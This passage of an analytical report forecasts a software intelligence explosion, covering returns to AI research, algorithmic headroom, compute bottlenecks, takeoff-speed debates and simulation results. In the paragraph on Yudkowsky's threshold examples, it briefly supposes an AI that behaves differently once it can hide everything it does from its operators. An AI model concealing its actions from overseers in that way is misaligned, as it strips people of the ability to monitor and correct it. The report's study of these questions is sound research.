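Davidson and Houlden allowed for overlap only at the top of their range, which they cut from 14 orders of magnitude to 10. The bottom still multiplies all seven lowest factors as if they were independent. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han suggest that this is too generous, because changes made together produced only about 70% of the orders of magnitude predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

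Applying the same discount to the whole range beyond the brain turns 4 to 14 orders of magnitude into about 3 to 10. The upper end agrees with Davidson and Houlden's adjusted figure, but the lower end is one order of magnitude below theirs. Total room for improvement would then be about 5 to 16 orders of magnitude. The discount comes from experiments that tested changes to language models, so it is only a rough guide to how improvements on the brain would combine.

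Davidson and Houlden also acknowledge that gains this large would exceed anything on record in AI training. They cite an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, with no examples of much larger gains. Gundlach and colleagues have since reported larger gains, by a factor of tens of thousands (more than four orders of magnitude), for developers whose compute grew along with the frontier.

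Those gains are a weak precedent for what AI could do on fixed hardware, because they are far smaller when compute stays constant. Gundlach and colleagues found that smaller developers saw algorithmic progress much closer to the pace of hardware improvements. Like Josephson, they argue that limits on compute could stop researchers from *discovering* better algorithms. Some of the room for improvement may therefore be out of reach without more chips.

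Computer hardware is a more encouraging precedent. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, a total of more than 10 orders of magnitude. An early forecast of that much growth would have sounded absurd too. But the growth took sixty years and depended on building new factories and machines, so it shows only that a technology can improve this much, not that learning algorithms will.

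There is also more historical evidence about how much compute new algorithms save than about how much they increase ability. Davidson's method of running new algorithms at an older scale would measure the increase in ability, but the result becomes less reliable as the gain grows, because it requires extrapolating the old algorithms far beyond any actual run. A real gain of many orders of magnitude could therefore be very hard to confirm.

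Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they have little evidence and that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence their results. They call the distance to effective limits an especially uncertain assumption. The range is not a 95% interval, and the true value could easily fall outside it.

Some room for improvement will very likely remain when AGI arrives, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first AI able to automate research also learned about as efficiently as any AI could. Two to four orders of magnitude is a reasonable estimate if AGI takes 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train and the usual estimate of the brain's computation is roughly right. Ten or more orders of magnitude would require several large improvements over the brain that nobody has demonstrated, and their gains would mostly have to multiply together.

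## Do improvements get harder to find faster than AI can find them?

A software intelligence explosion requires more than room for improvement. Better algorithms make it possible to run more AI researchers, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research (r), defined as the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

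### Why the threshold is one

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model in their March 2025 paper for Forethought. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The number of researchers doubles each time, but the number of papers needed triples, so progress slows.

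If each doubling instead takes only 50% more work than the last, the second takes three papers and one and a half months, and the third takes just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into eight months.

For any value of r, each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the one before, and twice as many researchers do it. Therefore:

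time for the next doubling = time for the last × 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes more.

Efficiency can still rise quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first year. If r were 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

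### Estimating r from human research

We can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because the same ratio describes human researchers. The usual method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of people working on it. Eth and Davidson make a very rough estimate this way for algorithms of all kinds. The median type improved 28% a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They take most of their other figures from Epoch AI's studies of particular fields. Tadepalli lists a newer estimate for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

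| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a standard kind of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

The estimates differ by a factor of five, and each is imprecise. The 90% interval for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, and Ho and Whitfill's range for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. All the estimates come from periods when compute was growing, which may make the returns to human effort look too high. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI research is 1 to 4, which they lower to 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed.

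In the Forethought paper that estimated the remaining room for improvement, Davidson and Houlden start with a figure for image recognition, which they think has the best data, and then adjust that figure five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
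| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Training runs stop getting larger | 1.7 |
| People and weaker AI use up easier ideas by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment converts gains in training efficiency into gains in research labour, which r has to measure. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model with the same compute, and that model may be worth more than two of the old ones as a researcher. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of AI researchers, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2.

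Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 1.45 to account for post-training, which is largely a guess. The reduction from 4 to 3, which allows for a company having no new chips for experiments, is also a guess. The next reduction is based on more data. Researchers may find easy improvements whenever training runs reach a new size, a form of the scale-dependence discussed earlier, and they would lose this source of progress on fixed hardware. OpenAI measured progress in image recognition at a fixed level of ability and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI's less restrictive method gave a doubling time of nine months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16.

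These choices matter because the estimate of r, 1.2, is close to 1. Using 1.7 in the first adjustment and leaving the others unchanged lowers r to 1.0, while using 2.5 raises it to 1.5. Leaving out the post-training adjustment lowers r to 0.8, which would make progress slow down instead of accelerating explosively. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and think it is about 60% likely to be above 1 when AI takes over the research.

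They also check what happens if better algorithms let AI researchers run on less compute but don't make them more capable. This gives an r of 1 to 2, close to the main estimate, but it leaves out all three downward adjustments. Applying them in the same proportions would reduce the range to about 0.3 to 0.6. The case for an r above 1 on fixed hardware therefore depends heavily on AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

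An r of 1.2 produces less acceleration in practice than in the toy model. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling AI labour speeds up research by only 23%, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work and have to share compute for experiments. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 97% as long as the one before, compared with 89% in the toy model. If 11 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains remain, with 3.3 doublings in each, and r falls steadily as improvements run out, progress would peak at only about 14% faster than immediately after full automation.

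Nearly all the speed in this median case comes from the initial eightfold jump at full automation. The feedback loop matters much more if r is high. With r at 2.5, before any decline, the rate of progress would double with roughly every five doublings of efficiency.

### How gains before AGI reduce the returns after it

The reduction in r from 1.7 to 1.2 matters for the split between earlier and later progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero at the effective limits. For this calculation they put the limits ten orders of magnitude away, so an r of 1.7 falls by 0.17 with each order of magnitude. They expect about three orders of magnitude of further progress by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5, to 1.2.

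One more order of magnitude of progress would bring r to the threshold of 1. If r starts at 1.7, it falls below 1 after about four orders of magnitude. If people and weaker AI systems make that much progress before full automation, the feedback loop will be too weak for progress to accelerate when AI takes over the research, even though about six orders of magnitude remain.

With a steady decline, the returns at full automation are:

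r at automation = r now × (1 − share of remaining improvement already used)

"Now" means the time of the estimate, roughly 2025. The share covers only the improvement still available then, so earlier progress, from 2012 on, doesn't count. For r to be above 1 at automation, the share used by that point has to be less than 1 − 1/r, where r is the value now. This limit is 41% if r is now 1.7 and 67% if it is now 3.

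So progress before AGI can prevent an explosion even if it is less than half of the progress that remains. On Davidson and Houlden's figures, about two-fifths is enough. The gains after AGI could span more orders of magnitude than those before it and still arrive at a slowing pace.

The number of orders of magnitude of progress needed to reach the threshold depends on how far away the limits are, but the two-fifths figure doesn't. Davidson and Houlden elsewhere use a midpoint of 14 orders of magnitude for the room left above the AI of 2025. If r's decline is spread over those 14, r would be 1.3 after three orders of magnitude of progress and would reach the threshold after almost six.

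Using up four orders of magnitude takes more than eight years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and four years if they improve tenfold. Eth and Davidson infer that an explosion is more likely if AGI comes soon, because r will have had less time to fall. This is true for a given rate of progress, but if AGI comes soon *because* algorithms improved unusually fast, r may already have fallen much of the way.

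A steady decline is also only an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might drop while progress is still far from the limits, if many improvements can only be found through enormous experiments. Or they might hold up until the last order of magnitude before the limits, in which case progress before AGI would do little to prevent an explosion. The historical data give one average value of r for each field, so we can't use them to determine which pattern is right.

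### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Davidson and Houlden start from the moment when AI can do all AI research. In October 2026, Tadepalli asked whether progress could become self-sustaining while people still did some of the research. Answering that question requires separating two kinds of improvement that a single r combines.

In standard models of research, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on them per unit of compute. The tasks depend on each other, so great progress on some can't fully make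 up for slow progress on others.

An explosion requires two ratios to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

The parameter σ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If σ were lower, the remaining human tasks would slow research more, and AI would have to take them over faster.

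If AI's efficiency improves fast enough but the range of tasks it can do grows too slowly, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute while everyone waits for people to finish theirs. If AI instead learns to do more tasks but needs as much compute as before for each one, the company has to spread the same chips over all of them. AI can then do a larger share of the research, but the total amount of AI labour hasn't increased.

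Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the continuous growth rates, 0.92 and 0.86, gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli estimates capability by combining METR's time horizons with the time people needed for 96 of METR's tasks. Under the fitted distribution, doubling the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), but the simulations' median is lower, at 2.01.

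In 200,000 simulations with inputs varied across the range of published evidence, both conditions for an explosion hold in 49%. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the evidence is too noisy to support a precise probability.

The more robust result is that efficiency is usually the weak point, with the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress lead to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Efficiency has to improve by more than about 2.4-fold a year to meet the condition. The returns are 0.8 at twofold and would be 2.7 at Epoch AI's central guess of tenfold. Much of the disagreement about an explosion therefore stems from disagreement about the rate of past progress,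 although Tadepalli mainly needs the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to *run*, and Epoch AI's guess is about training.

The capability estimate is the less reliable of the two, despite its wide margin. It assumes that METR's tasks have the same mix of lengths as real AI research, and that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. GPT-5's uneven results on tasks near its horizon contradict the second assumption.

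Tadepalli's model also has no effective limits, so its returns never fall. With Davidson and Houlden's steady decline added, efficiency returns of 1.07 would drop below 1 after AI developers had used about 7% of the remaining improvement, or two-thirds of an order of magnitude if ten remain. An explosion that only just begins under Tadepalli's central estimate would therefore end almost immediately, unless the true efficiency returns are well above that estimate.

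### Growth spurts

A feedback loop can also be strong at first and then stall because it improves only part of the system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a growth spurt and considers a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve.

Suppose a system's two algorithms each use half its compute. If AI makes the second one a hundred times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the system is about twice as efficient. Another hundredfold gain in the same algorithm reduces the total to just over 50, an improvement of 1%. Progress slows because the unimproved algorithm now uses almost all the compute, even though the first gain might have looked like the start of an explosion. Progress picks up again only if AI learns to improve that algorithm too.

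A component can also have little room to improve. If the software that runs a model's arithmetic uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfect engineering can only double its speed. Other components have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have large gains left.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check. Telling whether a model runs faster is easy, but finding out whether a new network design is better can take an expensive training run. Some of the easiest work to check, such as fitting software to particular hardware, can also yield only limited gains, which makes an explosion less likely. This is a reason to be cautious about the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, which could be a short-lived speedup concentrated in the parts of research that AI already does well.

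Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty develop a similar idea in a 2026 model, comparing research to picking apples from a tree. As Tadepalli describes it, AI can pick apples up to a certain height, and AI labour is abundant. Once AI has picked everything within reach, more of the same AI brings little further progress. Better AI models can reach higher, but the process continues only if the apples already picked improve the next model enough to reach a worthwhile new batch. Cunningham and colleagues say that people have widely observed these quickly diminishing returns when AI optimises algorithms on its own.

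Counting AI researchers is misleading in the apple-picking model, because a company with 100 million of them may be no better off than one with a million if they can all reach only the same height. Tadepalli makes much the same point about Radford and the first-year students. But Cunningham and Shetty assume that AI labour is plentiful, so they leave out the limit on it that Tadepalli considers most important.

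Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the overall loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. Gaining one point on Epoch AI's capability index takes roughly 15% more effective compute, so better algorithms alone could produce that gain if research effort rose by about 15%. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

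The gain so far appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI's contribution went from nothing to the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. The figure also covers only people's work, not research as a whole. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort, or adds about 4% a point.

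This is an average over more than a year, and the latest points have probably been worth more than the first ones. The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, with the other figures unchanged, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026 but don't rule out that it soon could be.

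### Compute for experiments

Many sceptics think experiments are the main bottleneck. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it, so a company with fixed hardware could have millions of brilliant automated researchers waiting for the same chips. Each new discovery may also take more experiments as the easy ideas run out.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson makes the objection precise with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery:

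speed of progress = (½ × compute<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × labour<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Compute and labour both start at 1, and the parameter ρ determines how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, fixed compute limits speed to 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>, however much labour is available. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress at most 32-fold.

The table adds the speed this formula gives for 900 times as much labour, the increase that Davidson and Houlden assume at full automation.

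| ρ | Speed with 900 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30× | No maximum |
| −0.15 | 13× | 102× |
| −0.2 | 10× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 5× | 6× |
| −1 | 2× | 2× |

If ρ is −0.4, full automation immediately brings progress close to its maximum speed. Adding more AI researchers then hardly helps, and progress soon slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. If ρ is −0.2, adding more AI researchers could still make research about three times as fast, so progress has some room to accelerate.

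Erdil and Barnett doubt that an explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude, which fits the stronger version of this bottleneck. Davidson quotes an Epoch AI post that agrees. The post cites a study of American manufacturing with a ρ of about −0.4, and argues that a similar value in AI research would end an explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. But it also says that nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Davidson can't fully reconstruct where the tenfold limit comes from, but accepts that a maximum speed that low would make an explosion very unlikely.

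Davidson mainly objects that factories are a poor guide. Economists typically estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, but an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also count workers without considering that they could become smarter or think faster. When a forecasting team asked eight AI researchers what would happen if every employee were as good as the company's best, their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast.

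Researchers can also get more from each experiment. They can find bugs before using any chips, stop unpromising runs early and choose tests more carefully. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by 40%. This suggests that experiments matter but researchers can adapt quite well to having fewer. It is less clear that they could adapt to a thousandth as much compute each.

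Davidson replies that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute, researchers can train twice as many such models. The number of experiments then grows along with AI labour, so the formula's assumption that this input is fixed no longer holds.

A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are close in size to the largest training run. Better algorithms don't allow more of these experiments, because the company uses the gains to make its best model more capable. But Davidson points out that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than a decade ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. He adds that progress hasn't slowed. This is fairly strong evidence against an absolute bottleneck, but a weaker one could remain, because the much larger number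 of researchers may have made up for the lost experiments.

Data from AI companies could in principle settle the argument. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined people and research compute between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The paper measured how strongly the companies shifted from people to compute in response, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra AI labour can make up for fixed compute, but if it is below 1, compute eventually becomes a hard limit.

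Their first estimate was 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. They then accounted for the growing size of frontier models by counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, which gave an estimate of −0.10. Negative values make no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

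Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and they had to guess the most important quantity, research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. Assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments each company can run, which probably pushes the second estimate towards zero. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

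Davidson guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, so the bottleneck would matter little at first but could stop an explosion after a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that better algorithms could raise effective compute by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year despite the bottleneck. He considers an explosion more likely than Erdil and Barnett do.

### Ideas nobody has tried

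All the estimates of r come from human research, so they may mislead us if AI is good at finding ideas that people overlook. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who also worked on the data experiments with Han, argues that it will be in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He thinks many improvements in AI research can be found without a profound new theory, by someone persistent enough to try a huge number of possibilities and knowledgeable enough to connect ideas from different fields.

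Patel's main evidence comes from mathematics. AI systems have solved hundreds of important open problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, often by combining known ideas in ways people had missed. They have shown much less ability to ask deep new questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because a company mainly wants to know whether a training method works. Working through a long list of plausible tricks would be tedious for people but could be extremely valuable.

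The history of the transformer also suggests that good ideas can be within reach for some time before anyone finds them. Patel reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented it two years before its publication in 2017, since several researchers had already seen what attention could do. This is easy to say in hindsight, when we know which of many half-developed ideas to combine. An earlier transformer would also have helped less at first, because its advantage grows with compute. But two years is a long delay for the most important design in modern AI, and less famous ideas may have taken longer to find.

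If human researchers have overlooked many ideas, returns would be higher for AI than for them. This could lift r above 1 when AI takes over, even if human researchers were finding progress increasingly difficult, but r might not stay there. In the apple-picking model, the overlooked ideas are apples that people could have reached but didn't notice, and AI can pick each of them only once. The result could be a large but temporary growth spurt, or a longer period of growth if those ideas help AI find others that nobody could have reached before.

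Many mathematical proofs also take little compute to check, while an idea about training AI may need thousands of chips to test. The analogy with mathematics therefore works best for improvements that show up in small experiments. If the most valuable improvements look useless until they are tried in a large training run, as Josephson suspects, AI researchers will have a long list of ideas and too little compute to test them.

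Another objection is that AI can only search for improvements if someone has defined what counts as one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replies that many useful measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. An idea developed for one purpose also often helps with others. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works for images and much else.

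Wu also doubts that AI can simply automate the supply of good training data. Patel replies that public text collections improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, and that machine-learning researchers did this work without needing expertise in other fields. Patel's argument doesn't apply to the demonstrations that companies buy from specialists. If further progress depends on that kind of data, more ideas about algorithms won't be enough.

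## What would the split imply for the timing and shape of an intelligence explosion?

Davidson and Houlden estimate r for the moment when AI takes over all AI research, but AI will probably do some of the research, and then most of it, before it can do all of it. Each weaker system that does part of the research brings AGI closer and uses up some of the easier improvements.

### The argument for a gradual takeoff

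Christiano made the best-known version of this argument in *Takeoff speeds*. Before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. If the great one would transform research, the mediocre one should already help a lot, and companies will use it as soon as they have it. In Forethought's example, if full automation makes software progress 30 times as fast, earlier systems may already have made it 10 times as fast, so the last step adds only a factor of three.

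A gradual takeoff can still be very quick. Christiano claims that progress will pass through intermediate speeds before reaching the highest ones, and this could happen within a few years.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a precursor can exist without having much effect. Physicists in Chicago had a nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction only about an hour before they had the first one that could. If each fission triggers 0.99 further fissions on average, one fission leads to about 100 in total and the reaction dies out. If each triggers 1.01, the reaction grows until something stops it, even though the pile's design is nearly the same.

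Yudkowsky gives other examples of this kind. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. An AI's behaviour could also change suddenly once it can hide everything it is doing from its operators, because it would no longer have the reason to wait that it had when it could hide only 95%.

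AI research may have a threshold like this. Suppose AI finishes its share of the tasks instantly, people do the rest at their usual speed, and nobody can do the tasks in parallel. Research is then ten times as fast when AI can do 90% of the work and 100 times as fast when it can do 99%. Automating the last 1% removes the limit on labour, leaving only the limit on compute. But a company has to pass 90% first, and if it takes six months to go from there to 99%, and experiments don't hold it back, it does at least five years' worth of research at its old pace in that time. The company would therefore find many of the easier gains before AI could do everything.

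The nuclear comparison fits r itself less well. A pile just below its threshold produces almost nothing, whereas progress only slows gradually when r is just below 1. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before when r is 1.2, and it would take 105% as long if r were 0.8. Even the company doing the research would find it hard to notice the difference within the first few doublings.

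Yudkowsky also argues that regulation and slow institutions keep weaker AI from having much effect on the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. This is a strong objection to Christiano's test based on world output, but a weak one inside an AI company, which can use its latest model for research immediately. METR's evidence from Anthropic favours Christiano, because AI seems to be speeding up research considerably while people still direct most of it, though there could still be a threshold further on.

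### When does takeoff start?

Davidson's 2023 model measures the time from when AI can do 20% of the work to when it can do all of it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model divides AI software and hardware development into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute is needed to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Each task that AI takes over adds to research effort, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over more tasks.

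If takeoff is measured from the 20% threshold, some algorithmic progress happens during takeoff but before AGI. If this period lasts three years, as in Davidson's central scenario, and algorithms improve tenfold a year, they improve by three orders of magnitude in that time. The claims that most of the remaining gains come before AGI and that most come during takeoff could therefore both be true.

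Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. Updating the model to reflect this moves its predicted date for AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Running the simulation

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation leaves out most of this run-up because it begins when AI can do all AI research. It holds compute fixed and models the feedback loop from that point. Its first input is the initial speed-up, meaning how much faster software improves once a company has 30 AI systems for each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast.

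Davidson and Houlden tried several ways to estimate this. Five AI researchers thought that such a workforce would speed up AI progress as a whole by between 2 and 20 times, with an average of 5, which corresponds to about 10 for software alone. When the researchers estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, the figure for software rose to 28. A simple economic formula gives 15:

30<sup>0.3</sup> × 30<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

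The first factor is for having 30 times as many researchers, and the second is for having them think 30 times as fast. The exponent is smaller for the number of researchers because they duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains.

They assume that software had been doubling every three months, measured by how much research labour it can supply. An eightfold speed-up cuts this to 3/8 of a month, or about 11 days. After that:

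time for the next doubling = time for the last × 2<sup>0.3 × (1/r − 1)</sup>

With r at 1.2, the first three doublings take 11.4, 11.0 and 10.7 days.

Acceleration stops when r has fallen from 1.2 to 1, a sixth of the way to the effective limits. The median distance to those limits is 11 orders of magnitude, or about 37 doublings of training efficiency, and a sixth of that is about six. But the simulation counts doublings of research labour, which are more frequent because better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper. At one doubling every three months, a year of software progress contains four. Software supplies half of all AI progress in the model, so a year of AI progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. If each order of magnitude corresponds to a year of AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, 11 orders contain 88 doublings, and acceleration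 lasts for about 15.

Progress peaks at 14% above its initial speed after roughly two months by the first count, and at about a third above it after roughly five months by the second.

Even by the second count, the feedback loop makes little difference to the median case over a year. If software improved eight times as fast for a year, with no further acceleration, the company would make eight years of software progress, equivalent to four years of AI progress. With the feedback loop and 88 doublings to the limits, it would make a little over four years of AI progress, because progress first speeds up and then slows down.

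### What the results depend on

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different values. They found a 57% chance that an intelligence explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and an 18% chance that it would compress at least ten. They trust these results to one significant figure at most, so about 60% and 20%.

The initial speed-up alone almost reproduces both results. Fitting three years of AI progress into one requires software to improve, on average, six times as fast as before, and fitting ten years into one requires it to improve 20 times as fast. In Davidson and Houlden's range, the initial speed-up is above 6 in 60% of cases and above 20 in 17%. The loop raises the total in some runs, while falling returns and nearby limits lower it in others. These effects roughly cancel.

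Short bursts of progress depend much more on the loop. The simulation gives a 41% chance of three years' progress in four months, which requires an average speed-up of 18 times. Only 21% of the initial speed-ups are that large, so in many of these runs progress must have accelerated a good deal after full automation. The value of r therefore matters more to the risk of having only a few months to respond than the one-year results suggest.

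At the bottom of the range, software improves only twice as fast. The scenario assumes that compute, which used to supply half of all progress, has stopped growing, so AI as a whole would improve no faster than before. Davidson and Houlden describe this assumption as conservative, since most companies would keep adding chips.

Three years of AI progress in a single year would be a lot. About three years separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, and about three more separated GPT-3.5 from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Six years of progress would be a millionfold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden, using an estimate by Greenblatt, suggest that such an increase could turn 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million thinking 120 times as fast. Each would also surpass top human experts by more than those experts surpass typical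 ones.

Fitting thirty years of AI progress into one year seems out of reach without a radically new approach to AI, because it would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement. Earlier writers considered much faster explosions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, thought it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks.

Accelerating progress would also require ever shorter training runs. A company could use some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner instead of making the model more capable. Adding this to the simulation barely changes the one-year results.

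### Letting weaker AI take the easy gains

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their main simulation probably overstates the explosion, because weaker AI systems would bring software closer to its limits before full automation. They try to correct for this with a "gradual boost" variant. It starts with the AI of 2025, which speeds up software progress by 10%, and raises the boost steadily to its full value over five years.

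The variant simulates the gains made before full automation, so Davidson and Houlden no longer subtract them in advance. They raise the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the limits from 11 orders of magnitude to 14. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from the gradual-takeoff argument. Davidson and Houlden presume that the more aggressive values are responsible. The equations may also contribute, since they let research labour grow in step with software from the start, as if AI were already doing all the research. That makes the loop too strong early on, though weakening it would also leave more improvements for later. The variant therefore shows that an early start need not prevent an explosion if there is enough left to find,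 but not that early gains make one larger.

### Early or late gains, small or large headroom

The effect of the split is easier to see if we vary the gains made before AGI and the gains still possible after it separately. Suppose that AGI, meaning full automation of AI research, needs 100,000 times today's effective compute, or five orders of magnitude. At the rate Tadepalli uses, frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or 0.65 orders of magnitude.

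If algorithms improve tenfold a year, AGI arrives in 5 / (1 + 0.65), or about 3 years, and algorithms supply 3 of the 5 orders of magnitude. If they improve only twofold a year, AGI takes 5.3 years and algorithms supply 1.6 orders. In either case, the headroom when AGI arrives can be 4 or 12 orders.

The table assumes that r is 1.7 today and falls steadily towards the limits, and that compute stays fixed after AGI. It uses the simulation's formula, an initial eightfold speed-up and eight labour doublings for each order of magnitude.

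| Gains before AGI | Headroom at AGI | Share of remaining gains made before AGI | AGI arrives in | Peak software speed | AI progress in the first year after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (3 orders) | Small (4 orders) | 43% | 3 years | 8× | 2 years |
| Early (3 orders) | Large (12 orders) | 20% | 3 years | 17× | 6 years |
| Late (1.6 orders) | Small (4 orders) | 29% | 5.3 years | 9× | 3 years |
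| Late (1.6 orders) | Large (12 orders) | 12% | 5.3 years | 28× | 7.5 years |

If gains come early and headroom is small, AGI comes soon, but r is already slightly below 1. Progress still speeds up abruptly, but the speed-up begins to fade at once, and after a year or two further progress depends mostly on new chips. If gains come late and headroom is large, AGI arrives latest and the change that follows is fastest.

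Headroom has a much larger effect on the explosion than the timing of earlier gains. Raising it from 4 to 12 orders of magnitude more than doubles the progress in the first year, while moving gains from late to early takes off only a year or so. Early gains mainly change the date of AGI. Headroom also determines whether AI could eventually reach 4 or 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute on the chips available when AGI arrives, although the last few orders would come slowly.

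The share of progress made before AGI is a poor guide to the timing and shape of an intelligence explosion. That share is 29% with late gains and small headroom, and 20% with early gains and large headroom. AGI arrives more than two years later in the first case, although we might expect a higher share to mean an earlier arrival. The amount of progress after AGI also differs by a factor of two between the two cases.

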